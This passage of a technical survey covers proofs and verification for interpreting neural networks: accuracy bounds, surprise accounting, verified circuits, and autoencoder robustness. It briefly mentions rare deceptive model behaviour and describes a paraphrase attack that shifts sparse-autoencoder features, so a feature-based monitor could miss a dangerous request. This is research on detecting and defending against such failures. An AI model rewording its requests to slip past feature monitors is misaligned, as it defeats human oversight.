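To shorten the proof further, the program must avoid checking every combination of three numbers, which requires relying more on the learned mechanism. Numbers far below the largest receive little attention, so the program can treat them as a group. It assumes that the third number is whichever member of the group would do the most harm when copied. If the model is still right in that worst case, the program counts the whole group as right, and otherwise it counts the whole group as wrong. It also bounds the direct path separately from the OV circuit. This sub-cubic proof takes about $2^{21}$ operations, but the guaranteed accuracy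 drops to 0.702.

Bounding parts separately can lose much more than that. Suppose one part contributes $y$ and another contributes $-y + z$, where $y$ lies between 0 and 10 and $z$ between $-1$ and 1. The lowest possible sum is $-1$, but adding the separate minimums, 0 and $-11$, gives a bound of $-11$ because it uses $y = 0$ in the first part and $y = 10$ in the second. Interval bounds on the paired ReLUs of the constructed network are loose for the same reason. Gross and colleagues reduce the loss by averaging the second part over $z$ and moving that average, $-y$, into the first part. The first part is then always 0, the second is $z$, and the bound is exactly $-1$. Without this trick, the sub-cubic proof guarantees only 0.349.

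| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 0.9992 | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 0.9531 | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 0.702 | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | $2^{21}$ | 0.349 | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention scores | $2^{22}$ | 0.675 | $2^{12}$ |

The proof in the last row uses more of the interpretation by replacing the matrix of attention scores with a much simpler one, in which the score depends mainly on the size of the number. This proof should save computation as models grow, but on this model it took about twice as many operations as the ordinary sub-cubic proof.

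The reduction in computation compared with brute force is much larger on longer sequences. For a model that finds the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and guarantees at least 88.4% accuracy. The same proof program works on every model of this type.

### Counting what remains unexplained

Unexplained dimensionality measures how much of the model a proof treats as unknown. It is the number of values still needed to describe the model's behaviour completely, if the structure the proof assumes is correct. Brute force treats the whole model as unknown, with 64 scores for each of $64^4$ sequences, or $2^{30}$ values. The cubic proof treats five matrices as unknown, three with $64 \times 64$ entries and two with $4 \times 64$, for a total of 12,800 values, or $2^{14}$ to the nearest power of two.

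Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs tend to have fewer unexplained dimensions, which they take as evidence that short proofs require understanding. But part of this correlation follows from the definition, since a program has to check whatever it treats as unknown. They also designed all 102 kinds of proof themselves and didn't test whether an automatic search could find an equally short proof without an interpretation, as a program can for the inequality $h_1 \ge h_2$.

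Across all the proofs, those that use more of the interpretation tend to give weaker accuracy guarantees, because each simplification discards real detail about the model. Among proofs of the same kind, however, the guarantee is usually stronger for models that match the interpretation more closely. In one group of proofs that simplify the attention scores, how close a model's scores came to depending on a single pattern explained about 41% of the variation in the guarantee.

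Writing proofs also showed where the interpretation was incomplete. Gross and colleagues couldn't find a bound for the OV circuit that took little compute and didn't require multiplying out its matrices. They knew that the circuit copies numbers but not how its smaller matrices combine to do so.

### Why small errors lead to a useless bound

Researchers often test an interpretation by removing the parts of the network it doesn't explain, or replacing them with typical values, and checking whether the network still works. A proof must instead assume that each unexplained part takes the values that would do the most harm.

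This can ruin a bound even when the interpretation is nearly exact. In the matrix of attention scores, the pattern "larger numbers get more attention" is about 600 times as strong as the next strongest pattern. The rest is small and looks like noise. But the matrix is a product of several smaller matrices, and multiplying them out is one of the steps that a short proof tries to avoid. When Gross and colleagues simplified each smaller matrix first and then assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the resulting guarantee useless.

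As a rough calculation, suppose four matrices multiply to give the attention scores, and the vectors passed between them have length 32, as in this model. Each entry in the product of the four error matrices is then a sum of $32^3 = 32{,}768$ terms. If the terms have equal size and random signs, they mostly cancel, and the sum is typically about 181 times the size of one term. A worst-case bound must allow for every term having the same sign, which makes the sum 32,768 times the size of one term. Each additional multiplication increases the gap by another factor of about 5.7.

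The program could prove that the errors cancel by multiplying out the matrices, but that would make the proof longer again. Gross and colleagues call these structureless errors and consider them a main obstacle to short proofs. They speculate that in many networks there is no short, understandable reason why the errors don't build up. If so, better interpretability alone wouldn't remove the problem, because there would be no further mechanism to find.

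The table above omits the worst results. One sub-cubic proof simplifies the direct path and uses a cruder bound on what is left over. It guarantees an accuracy of about 0.0003%, or roughly 57 of the 16.8 million sequences.

### What a guarantee of average accuracy covers

These proofs guarantee average accuracy over all sequences, whereas a local robustness query allows no exceptions. The guarantee of 0.9531 leaves up to about 787,000 sequences unproved. If someone asked a verifier whether there is a sequence that one of these models gets wrong, the correct answer would usually be sat, since the models get about 13,000 sequences wrong on average.

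The program proves correctness for particular groups of sequences before it adds them up, so it could guarantee the answer on a specific group. But its inputs are separate sequences of whole numbers, whereas a robustness query about an image covers a continuous box of inputs. No weighted-average argument lets a program verify a ReLU network over that box by checking only a few chosen points. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, and Gross and colleagues leave the effects of rounding to future work.

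The researchers compared their proofs with brute force, not with tools such as α,β-CROWN, and they didn't try to fix a verifier that had timed out. The results therefore support the claim that understanding a network's mechanism can make a proof shorter, but they don't establish that this understanding is needed to fix a timeout.

### Modular addition and permutations

The largest-number model has no ReLUs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applied the same approach to a transformer with a layer of 512 ReLUs. This transformer adds two numbers and wraps around at 59, so $40 + 30$ gives 11.

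Earlier research had found that the ReLU layer doubles the frequency of the waves that such models use to represent numbers. But it had established this by running the layer on every input, which doesn't explain how the layer does it. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons together approximate an integral. For inputs $a$ and $b$, a possible answer $c$ and a frequency $k$, the integral is

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \max\!\big(0, \cos(\tfrac k2(a+b) + \phi)\big)\,\cos(kc + 2\phi)\, d\phi \;=\; \tfrac23 \cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

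Each neuron contributes the area of one rectangle under the curve, at its own value of $\phi$. The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct sum, so that answer gets the highest score.

This interpretation allows a bound for all inputs at once. The part of the curve that needs bounding has a slope of at most 2, so the error of each rectangle depends only on its position and width. The program reads these from the weights and adds up the errors in one pass over the neurons, without running the layer on any pair of numbers.

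For the model they studied most closely, the bound on the relative error was between 0.48 and 0.70, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was between 0.03 and 0.05. A bound below 1 means that the integral explains part of the layer's output on every input, but these bounds are 11 to 16 times larger than the real errors. Much of the looseness arises because neighbouring rectangles make errors in opposite directions, and the researchers had no efficient way to prove how much these errors cancel. The bounds also apply only to the ReLU layer's output, not to the share of sums that the model gets right.

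Yip and colleagues trained 151 of these models too. In 100 of them, every neuron had matching input and output frequencies, as the explanation requires. These 100 models used 358 frequencies in total, and the actual error was below 0.1 for 295 of them. For those 295, the median error bound was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for a bound that doesn't use the integral.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proofs to compare competing interpretations. Their networks have one hidden layer of ReLUs and learn to combine two of the 120 rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier groups had described different algorithms for networks like these. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found that the networks learn a small set of vectors that the rearrangements permute, a structure both earlier groups had missed.

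Their program takes the network's weights and an interpretation, and returns a lower bound on accuracy. It uses the interpretation to build an idealised network, then computes that network's margin and how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised network's. The bound must be valid even if the interpretation is wrong. Otherwise, the interpretation could just be the statement "this network is 100% accurate", and the program would return 100% as the bound.

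The new interpretation gave a guarantee of at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, and the program ran three times as fast as brute force. With the earlier interpretations, the researchers couldn't obtain a useful guarantee faster than brute force. Proofs can therefore help researchers choose between plausible interpretations. But a weak guarantee could mean either that the network works differently from the interpretation or that the bound is too loose.

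Both tasks have very few inputs, with 3,481 pairs for addition and 14,400 for the rearrangements. Brute force can check either one quickly, so the proofs are useful mainly as tests of the method. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds on much larger models, where noise from superposition adds to the errors. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features interfere with each other.

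### Replacing the proof with an estimate

ARC, which funded the work on the largest-number model, thinks provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal, and the compounding errors above illustrate why. In its heuristic explanations, ARC instead assumes that parts of a network don't interact unless someone has found that they do.

In an example from ARC, researchers may explain why a neuron in an image classifier detects curves by pointing to its connections to an earlier neuron that also detects curves. To prove this, they would have to show that no other neuron cancels the earlier one's effect. In practice, they assume that no such neuron exists until someone finds one. ARC wants to make this kind of reasoning precise enough for a program to use.

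For the largest-number model, ARC's explanation roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of bounding them. The resulting estimate can be too high or too low, and further evidence about the network can change it, whereas a proof remains valid regardless of later evidence.

### Surprise accounting

With a proof, people can judge an explanation by the proof's length and the tightness of its bound. ARC proposes a similar measure for heuristic explanations, called surprise accounting:

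$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise that remains given the explanation}.$$

Both terms are measured in bits, so they can be added. One bit is the surprise of correctly guessing a fair coin toss. The first term counts the coincidences the explanation has to point out, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given those coincidences. A lower total means a better explanation.

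ARC demonstrates this on its logic circuit that always outputs "true". Without an explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs could produce "true" or "false", for a total of 256 bits of surprise.

Someone might first notice that the last gate is an OR gate. Stating this takes 1 bit, because the gate could have been AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs "true" three quarters of the time, so each of the 256 results is now less surprising. The remaining surprise is $256 \log_2(1/0.75)$, or about 106.25 bits.

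The next step is to compare the top half of the circuit with the bottom half. The NOT gates follow a regular pattern across 15 pairs of matching positions, which takes another 15 bits to describe. The pattern makes the two halves tend to disagree, which raises the estimated probability of "true" to 0.78125, but the total hardly changes.

Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs, so this observation adds 7 bits to the explanation. Together with the pattern of NOT gates, it explains why the two halves always give opposite answers, so no surprise remains.

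| What the explanation includes | Explanation (bits) | Remaining (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| the final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| and the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| and the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit, but the final step depends on it. Someone who kept only observations with a large immediate benefit might stop at 107 bits. A verifier can similarly miss a useful split or constraint if it scores each one only by how much it immediately improves the bound.

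The complete explanation happens to be a proof, but the earlier ones are only estimates. In other cases, even the best explanation might not be a proof. If the circuit scrambled its inputs like a cryptographic hash function, ARC wouldn't expect any explanation to do better than treating its output as random.

### What an estimate cannot settle

The constructed network shows what people lose when they replace a proof with an estimate. In this example, $P = 20$ and each input is drawn uniformly from $[-2, 1]$. A simple estimator might treat the output as normally distributed, with the correct mean and variance. The table compares the estimated and true rates at which the property $y > 0$ fails, for the original network and for the false version with a constant of 0.

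| Constant | Estimated probability of a violation | True probability | Correct answer to the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac14$ | about $1.4 \times 10^{-14}$ | 0 | unsat |
| 0 | about $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | about $3 \times 10^{-10}$ | sat |

Both estimates correctly indicate that a violation is very unlikely on a random input, but neither shows whether one exists. A more accurate estimator would get closer to the true probabilities but still wouldn't answer that question. Less is lost by using an estimate instead of a proof when the goal is average accuracy, because that is the quantity being estimated.

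An estimate also applies only to a particular distribution of inputs. If someone chooses inputs from the corner of the box where every $s_i$ is below $-1$, the false version fails every time.

### Estimating without running the network

ARC now compares its methods with random sampling. Its *Competing with sampling* proposes the matching sampling principle for estimating a network's average output. Under this principle, an algorithm with a suitable explanation of the network's structure should be able to do at least as well as random sampling in the same amount of time. The algorithm must derive its estimate from the structure instead of generalising from examples. ARC has no formal definition of this requirement, and *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the research, calls the principle a conjecture.

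The potential benefit is greatest for rare events. Suppose a harmful output requires three conditions, each with probability one in a million. If the conditions are independent, observing such an output by sampling would take around $10^{18}$ runs. Someone who knows they are independent can instead estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. If they are not independent, this estimate could be too low by a factor of up to $10^{12}$.

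These explanations depend on a network's internal structure, but ARC doesn't expect people to understand them. An explanation could be as large as the network and just as hard to read, as long as an algorithm can use it.

An explanation could simply state the answer, a problem that Wu, Jaburi and colleagues also had to avoid. They require the program's bound to be valid whatever interpretation it is given. ARC instead requires the algorithm to answer so many randomly chosen questions about the network that a short explanation couldn't list all the answers. It doesn't require the algorithm to check that the explanation is true. ARC thinks an explanation built up alongside training could include facts about how training selected the weights, even when those facts have no short proof.

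The clearest results so far are for feedforward networks (multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs) with random weights. ARC presents them in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). Its algorithm starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates an approximate distribution for each layer in turn, without running the network on any input. It tracks averages, variances and more complicated correlations between neurons.

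According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling on networks with four hidden layers of 256 ReLUs, across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. They sometimes reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. With about as much computation as drawing $N$ samples takes, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than $1/N$ to within 30%. But it often takes longer to run than sampling because ARC hasn't optimised it for real hardware. It also does worse as networks get deeper.

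A more serious limitation is that the algorithm relies on the weights being random. It ignores some correlations that training can make important. ARC expects to need extra information that identifies these correlations and changes as training proceeds. It compares its current result, for random networks, to the base case of a proof by induction. It has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. It has also launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a contest to improve the algorithms for random networks.

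Finding the right explanation for a trained network may be harder than using it. A comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* points out that an explanation of limited size must cover rare deceptive behaviour, which contributes nothing to the model's ordinary performance, without using up its space on all the other details that also contribute nothing. In a reply, someone who has since returned to ARC says the organisation had much clearer answers to most of these questions in 2026 than a year earlier.

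## Proving that an interpretation is true of the network

A diagnosis based on an interpretation is only as reliable as the interpretation. Someone who wrongly believed that the constructed network adds $\tfrac54$ to the average of its inputs would conclude that the property is false and that the verifier timed out because it missed the counterexample. They would then try stronger attacks, none of which could succeed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks.

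Ruling out such mistakes requires a proof that the interpretation stays close to the network on every allowed input, as Ladner and Althoff require of replacement networks. This is another verification query, and it can be harder than the original one. Suppose a verifier compares the constructed network with an exact copy of itself, and relaxes the ReLUs of the two copies separately with triangles. At $s_i = -1$, the relaxation allows a pair's bracket to be $\tfrac23$ in one copy and $-\tfrac13$ in the other, although both are really 0. The verifier's bound on the difference between the two outputs is therefore 1. With $P = 100$, proving that the outputs differ by at most $\tfrac14$ requires splits on at least 75 pairs in every case, and so at least $2^{75}$ leaves (about $4 \times 10^{22}$), compared with 6,272 for the original property.

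A verifier that detects the duplicate neurons can merge them and finish immediately. But an interpretation is usually a simplified version of the network, so its later neurons receive slightly different sums than the network's and can't be merged with them.

### Circuits with guarantees

Researchers usually test a circuit by patching, which means setting the activations of everything outside it to zero or to their averages, on some sample inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan replace the sample check with a proof. They define two guarantees for a circuit $C$ in a network $G$, with a chosen tolerance $\delta$:

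- Input robustness fixes the activations outside the circuit at constants and requires $|f_C(z) - f_G(z)| \le \delta$ for every input $z$ in a box around each reference input.
- Patching robustness keeps the circuit's input at a reference input $x$ and requires $|f_C(x) - f_G(x)| \le \delta$ whatever activations the rest of the network could produce on inputs in the box.

A verifier normally takes one network, so the researchers join the circuit and the full network into one. For input robustness, both halves receive the same input, and the property limits the difference between their outputs. For patching robustness, the circuit receives a fixed input, while the full network receives a varying input and passes the activations of its non-circuit neurons to the circuit.

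The search begins with the whole network and works backwards from the last layer. It removes a component only if α,β-CROWN proves that the remaining circuit still has the guarantee. If α,β-CROWN times out, the component stays. The researchers compared this with the same search using sample checks instead of proofs, on three image classifiers and on TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position from runway images. Each circuit had to work for three reference images. The table shows the results for input robustness.

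| Network | Components | Circuit size, sample checks | Of these, robust on the boxes | Circuit size, verified | Time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Digits | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The search accepts only robust circuits, so all the verified circuits are robust. They are only slightly larger than the circuits found with sample checks, most of which fail somewhere in a small box. The sample-checked circuits were mostly missing parts rather than including the wrong ones. On digits, turning a sample-checked circuit into the verified one would mean adding 4.1 neurons on average and removing only 0.8.

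The size advantage disappears on larger boxes. When the radius for digits rose from 0.01 to 0.05, the verified circuits grew from 15.8 neurons to 28.8 out of 34, so they included 85% of the network and hardly simplified it.

The guarantee for the classifiers also covers only the correct class's score, so the circuit could still predict another class. A separate test on digits required the correct class to keep at least half its original lead over the runner-up. The circuits found by checking samples averaged 5.2 neurons, and 73% of them were robust, while the verified circuits averaged 12.0 neurons.

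Patching robustness has a different weakness. If the box shrinks to a single point, the neurons outside the circuit keep the values they have in the full network, so even an empty circuit passes. The verified circuits for digits grew from 11.3 neurons at a radius of 0.005 to 23.2 at 0.05. In one run of a related experiment that required both guarantees, the search removed every component. So a small circuit may only mean that the box was too small for the other neurons to change much.

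### Timeouts when checking circuits

Each branch-and-bound query had a limit of 45 seconds. For circuits found with sample checks, 1% of the input robustness queries timed out on CIFAR-10 and digits, 1.6% on traffic signs and 5% on TaxiNet. These rates are low, but the networks are small. Patching robustness, which lets the activations outside the circuit vary, was harder to check. Those queries timed out in 2% of cases on TaxiNet, 6.2% on traffic signs and 12% on digits. On CIFAR-10, 31% timed out even with a limit of 120 seconds.

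The published robustness percentages exclude these cases. On CIFAR-10, 46.4% of the circuits found with zero patching counted as patching-robust. With the excluded cases counted as undetermined, the true share could be anywhere from 32% to 63%.

### More than one faithful circuit

Even a proved circuit may not be the only one that works. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* illustrates this with a toy network that combines the outputs of six components by exclusive or, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network takes two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and always outputs $x_2$. Component $v_1$ computes $x_2$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ both compute $x_1$, and $v_4$ and $v_5$ both compute the exclusive or of $x_1$ and $x_2$. The last component always outputs 0.

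The circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ gives the right output, and removing any one component breaks it. But $v_2$ and $v_3$ cancel each other out, so $v_1$ also works by itself. A search that removes one component at a time can therefore stop before it finds the smaller circuit. This can't happen if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. Requiring both guarantees together provably ensures this property, provided that the box for patching contains the box for inputs and that activations from different inputs can be freely combined.

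But the circuit $\{v_2, v_4\}$ also computes $x_2$, and neither of its components can be removed. It is just as faithful as $\{v_1\}$ but describes a different way of computing the answer, so a proof of faithfulness isn't enough to choose between them.

One way to look for the smallest circuit is to find sets of components whose removal always breaks faithfulness. Any faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each such set, which gives a lower limit on its size. On images of digits, the researchers tested all sets of up to three neurons, which took thousands of verifier calls per image. They found that some of the circuits from the ordinary search were as small as possible.

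Finding a circuit is only part of an interpretation, because it identifies which components are enough to reproduce an output but not what they compute.

### Checking an interpretation step by step

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues treat an interpretation as a program whose steps should match the network's steps. They divide the network into components $t_1, \dots, t_n$ and the program into the same number of steps $h_1, \dots, h_n$. Since the network works with vectors and the program with readable symbols, someone also has to supply functions $a_i$ that read symbols from activations, and functions that turn symbols back into activations. Their four main axioms require that:

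- after any number of steps, the program's symbols match the symbols read from the network
- each step of the program, given the symbols read from the network just before it, produces the symbols read just after it
- the network's final output stays the same if the program replaces its first $i$ components
- the output also stays the same if the program replaces any single component

Each of these has to hold with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$ on inputs drawn from a chosen distribution. Written out, the requirement that symbols match after $i$ steps is

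$$\Pr\big[a_i(t_i \cdots t_1(x)) = h_i \cdots h_1(a_0(x))\big] \ge 1 - \epsilon.$$

Testing each step separately isn't enough because errors can add up. If each of 20 steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, and no two steps are wrong on the same input, the program could be wrong on every input. Palumbo and colleagues point out that a well-known analysis of a modular addition model gave evidence for individual steps but not for steps in sequence. Two earlier frameworks for testing interpretations, causal abstraction and causal scrubbing, compare outputs but tend not to check directly that the intermediate results match.

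The researchers used their axioms to guide an analysis of a small transformer that decides whether logical formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables can be made true. They concluded that the model first splits the formula into clauses and then tries different assignments of true and false to the variables. They inferred the first step from attention patterns and the second by fitting decision trees.

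The axioms are checked by sampling, which takes little compute but doesn't cover every input. If 10,000 random tests find no violations, one can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 0.03%. This bound is useful for describing typical behaviour, but it can't settle a verification query, because violations can be much rarer, as in the constructed network with a constant of 0.

Requiring the axioms to hold on every input would turn them into verification queries. A query about a single step would be smaller than one about the whole network, but it would have to cover every activation the earlier steps can produce.

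### Replacement networks under paraphrase

Researchers often interpret a replacement network instead of the language model itself. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the vector that a layer passes on, and a transcoder reproduces the output of a layer's feedforward part. Both have a wide hidden layer of neurons, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Another language model labels each feature by summarising the text that activates it.

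Ladner and Althoff tested whether the 20 most active features stay the same when the wording changes. They measured overlap as the number of features shared by the two sets divided by the number that appear in either, so 1 means the sets are identical and 0 means they share no features. The table gives the lowest overlap an attack found, averaged over layers.

| Model | Replacement network | One word replaced by a synonym | Whole sentence rephrased |
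|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | transcoder | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | transcoder | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.20 |

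An overlap of 0.37 means that about 11 of the 20 features stay the same. In one example, the sentence asks how to culture a sample with laboratory equipment. Four of the eight most active features for the word "culture" in Gemma 2 2B concern biology, and after the attack none of those four is in the top eight. Someone who monitored the model through these features could miss a dangerous request. However, the attack searched the smallest convex set around the activations of several paraphrases, and the point it found, like the counterexamples in safeNLP, may not correspond to any actual sentence.

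A change in the features also doesn't prove that the replacement network is unfaithful, because the model's own behaviour may have changed. GPT-2 predicted a different next word for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases. Conversely, a replacement network whose features never changed would have perfect overlap without explaining anything about the model. Ladner and Althoff therefore also bound the reconstruction error itself, using their requirement that the replacement network match the original to within $\delta$ in every coordinate.

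They run both on the same set of inputs, subtract the outputs and use a verifier based on zonotopes to bound the difference. The verifier replaces each feature's activation function with a line and an error range. Because the wide hidden layer lies between two linear maps, the verifier can then multiply the matrices together and avoid representing the layer's full set of values, which would normally take a lot of computation. Checking one layer on one input took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

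For the autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, the verifier proved a typical $\delta$ below 1. Paraphrases can change the model's own activations by a similar amount, so this bound is not small. The bounds grew in later layers. The attacks also found larger errors there, so loose verification doesn't explain the whole increase.

### Training the interpretation to be provable

Ladner and Althoff then fine-tuned the autoencoder at layer 6 of GPT-2 with verifier bounds in its loss. This applies certified training to the interpretation and leaves the language model unchanged. The proven error bound fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell by 81%, to 13.9.

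Yet only two or three of the 20 most active features provably stayed in the top 20. The researchers attribute this to GPT-2's sensitivity to paraphrase. The test may also contribute, because it bounds each feature separately. It counts a feature as safe only if fewer than 20 others could reach its lowest value. Suppose one feature has the value $5 + t$ and another $4 + t$, with $t$ between $-1$ and 1. Their ranges are $[4, 6]$ and $[3, 5]$, so the test counts the second as one that could outrank the first, even though it is always lower by 1. Interval bounds lose precision on the paired ReLUs for the same reason.

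A smaller error also doesn't guarantee that conclusions about the model's output are correct. GPT-2 passes on vectors of 768 numbers, so if a later calculation adds them up with weights of $0.05$ or $-0.05$, an error of 0.1 in each number could change the result by as much as 3.84. How small $\delta$ needs to be depends on what the rest of the model does with the error. The autoencoder may also lack a feature for something important, and its labels wouldn't show that it was missing.

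### Why layer-by-layer proofs don't yet join up

These proofs apply to one layer at a time. Ideally, the verifier would compute all the activations that the allowed versions of a sentence can produce at each layer. Ladner and Althoff found that verifiers can't do this for the full model, because the computed sets become too large to be useful. They instead run paraphrases through the model, record the activations at each layer and build a set around them. This set isn't guaranteed to include the activations for every allowed combination of synonyms.

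They propose to close this gap by giving each layer a box of allowed inputs and proving that the layer's outputs always fall within the next layer's box. If this holds for every layer, the separate proofs combine into one for the whole model. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the current boxes are about five times too small. A larger box covers more inputs, which loosens the error bound for that layer and widens the range of outputs that the next box must contain. More computing time could tighten the bounds. They also suggest retraining the language model to be more robust, but the interpretation would then describe a different model.

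### Two attention heads with the same label

Attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that each compute their own attention weights, can be interpreted without a replacement network. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang and colleagues test whether a head's behaviour on one input persists when the input vectors change slightly. They check whether the same token still receives the most attention, whether chosen tokens keep at least a given share of the attention, and how concentrated the attention remains.

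Earlier researchers had labelled heads 0.1 and 0.10 of GPT-2 small "duplicate-token heads", meaning that they attend from a repeated word to its earlier occurrence. Zhang and colleagues tested both heads on 60 sentences with a repeated name. When each coordinate could change by up to 0.0005, they could prove that the most-attended token would stay the same for head 0.10 in 100% of cases, but they could prove this for head 0.1 in only 1.7%. When the limit was 0.001, the figures were 95% and 0%, and when it was 0.002, both were 0%.

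Inspecting single inputs reveals part of this difference, although the researchers say it can't. On the unchanged sentences, head 0.10 behaved as its label suggests in all 60 cases, and head 0.1 did so in only 36. The proofs also show that head 0.1 is much less stable. A failed proof doesn't by itself show instability, but loose bounds can explain little of the gap, because in this layer the method proved stability in 70.2% of cases overall and attacks found no change in 72.7%.

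The changes are also tiny compared with a change of wording. The researchers estimate that a range of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the results don't show what either head would do with another name.

Stable attention also doesn't mean that a head matters. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a tiny transformer with two heads to find a repeated token. The head with more stable attention was less useful, because the task requires attention to move when the repeated token does. Over 20 training runs, keeping the more responsive head gave 84.5% accuracy under attack, compared with 78.5% when the head was chosen by gradient size.

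### A sampled error estimate is not a proof

The comparison of the two heads is from GPT-2's first layer, where Zhang and colleagues have rigorous bounds. For deeper layers, they use a linear approximation and add an allowance for its error. To set the allowance, they estimate the error from samples and multiply it by 1.5 or 2. With this allowance, the method certified 47.9% of cases in GPT-2's second layer, while attacks found no change in 78.1%.

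Such an allowance can be too small for the constructed network. The network's linear approximation at the central point is the rule that adds $\tfrac54$ to the average of the inputs. With $P = 100$, the largest error among 1,000 random points in the box is typically about 0.16. Doubling it gives an allowance of 0.32, but the true error is 1 when every input is $-2$. Testing the corners of the box would reveal this error, but in a trained network nobody knows in advance where the largest error is.

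Zhang and colleagues describe all their certified results as sound, but they also state that the results for deeper layers rely on the sampled estimate. They provide a rigorous bound on the error as a fallback. On a small four-layer transformer, however, the sampled estimate was at most 1.33% of that bound. Using the bound instead would make the error allowance at least 75 times larger, and many of the results might no longer be certified.

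### Verifying an extracted program instead

Another option is to turn the network into a readable program and verify the program, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network that plays a game or controls a machine. The researchers proved that one such tree never loses a toy version of Pong and that another is a stable controller for balancing a pole on a cart.

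VIPER learns from the network's behaviour, so the tree may reach its decisions quite differently from the network. In *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), Michaud, Liao and colleagues extract the program from the network's internal states. Their method, MIPS, converts a small recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, into a machine with a finite number of states. It then finds simple formulas for how the states change and writes them as Python code. MIPS solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks.

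If the developer deploys the program instead of the network, a proof about the program applies directly, and the program only has to perform well enough, not match the network everywhere. If the developer keeps the network, the proof applies to it only if a second proof shows that the program and the network match closely enough on every allowed input. A decision tree that chooses the same action as the network in 99.9% of sampled situations still chooses a different one in one out of a thousand, and a single different action can lead to situations that the sample never included.

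A proof that the network matches an extracted program, combined with a proof that the program has the desired property, is a proof that the network has that property. If every proof of the property for the network is too long to find, at least one of these two proofs must also be too long, so extracting a program can't avoid the difficulty of the original query. The program can still help a verifier find a short proof that it would otherwise miss, because it shows where to divide the network into parts.

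In the constructed network, the program clips each $s_i + 1$ to the range from 0 to 1. A verifier can check each pair of ReLUs against the program separately, which takes $3P$ cases in total. If the pairs matched the program only to within 0.01, the average would also be off by at most 0.01, and the property would still follow. Errors can grow much larger in deeper networks. If each of ten layers doubles the error it receives and adds 0.01, the total can reach 10.23, which is far larger than most margins.

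## Repairing the network, the verifier or the property

When a verification query fails, a developer can change the network, the verifier or the property. Only changing the verifier keeps the original question. After either of the other changes, a proof applies to a different network or a different claim, and someone has to check that it still meets the original need. Some repairs use only bounds or running times that a program computes, while others require knowing what the network is for or how it works.

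### Training a network that is easier to prove

A developer may need to change a network because a property is true but too hard to prove, or because the property is false. In the first case, the developer can retrain the network with a loss that rewards easy proofs.

*Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* does this by discouraging unstable neurons. The bounds $l$ and $u$ of such a neuron have a negative product, so the method adds one term per ReLU to the training loss:

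$$-\tanh(1 + u\,l).$$

In the constructed network, every ReLU has $ul = -2$, so each term is about 0.76. Suppose training raises the first bias of each pair from 1 to 2 and lowers the second from 0 to $-1$. The first ReLU's input is then never negative and the second ReLU always outputs 0, so both are stable and each term falls to about $-0.76$. If the output weights also shrink to a third of their size, each pair contributes $(s_i + 2)/3$. Interval bounds then prove $y \ge \tfrac14$ in one pass for any $P$, including the $P = 400$ query that would otherwise take about 3,500 years.

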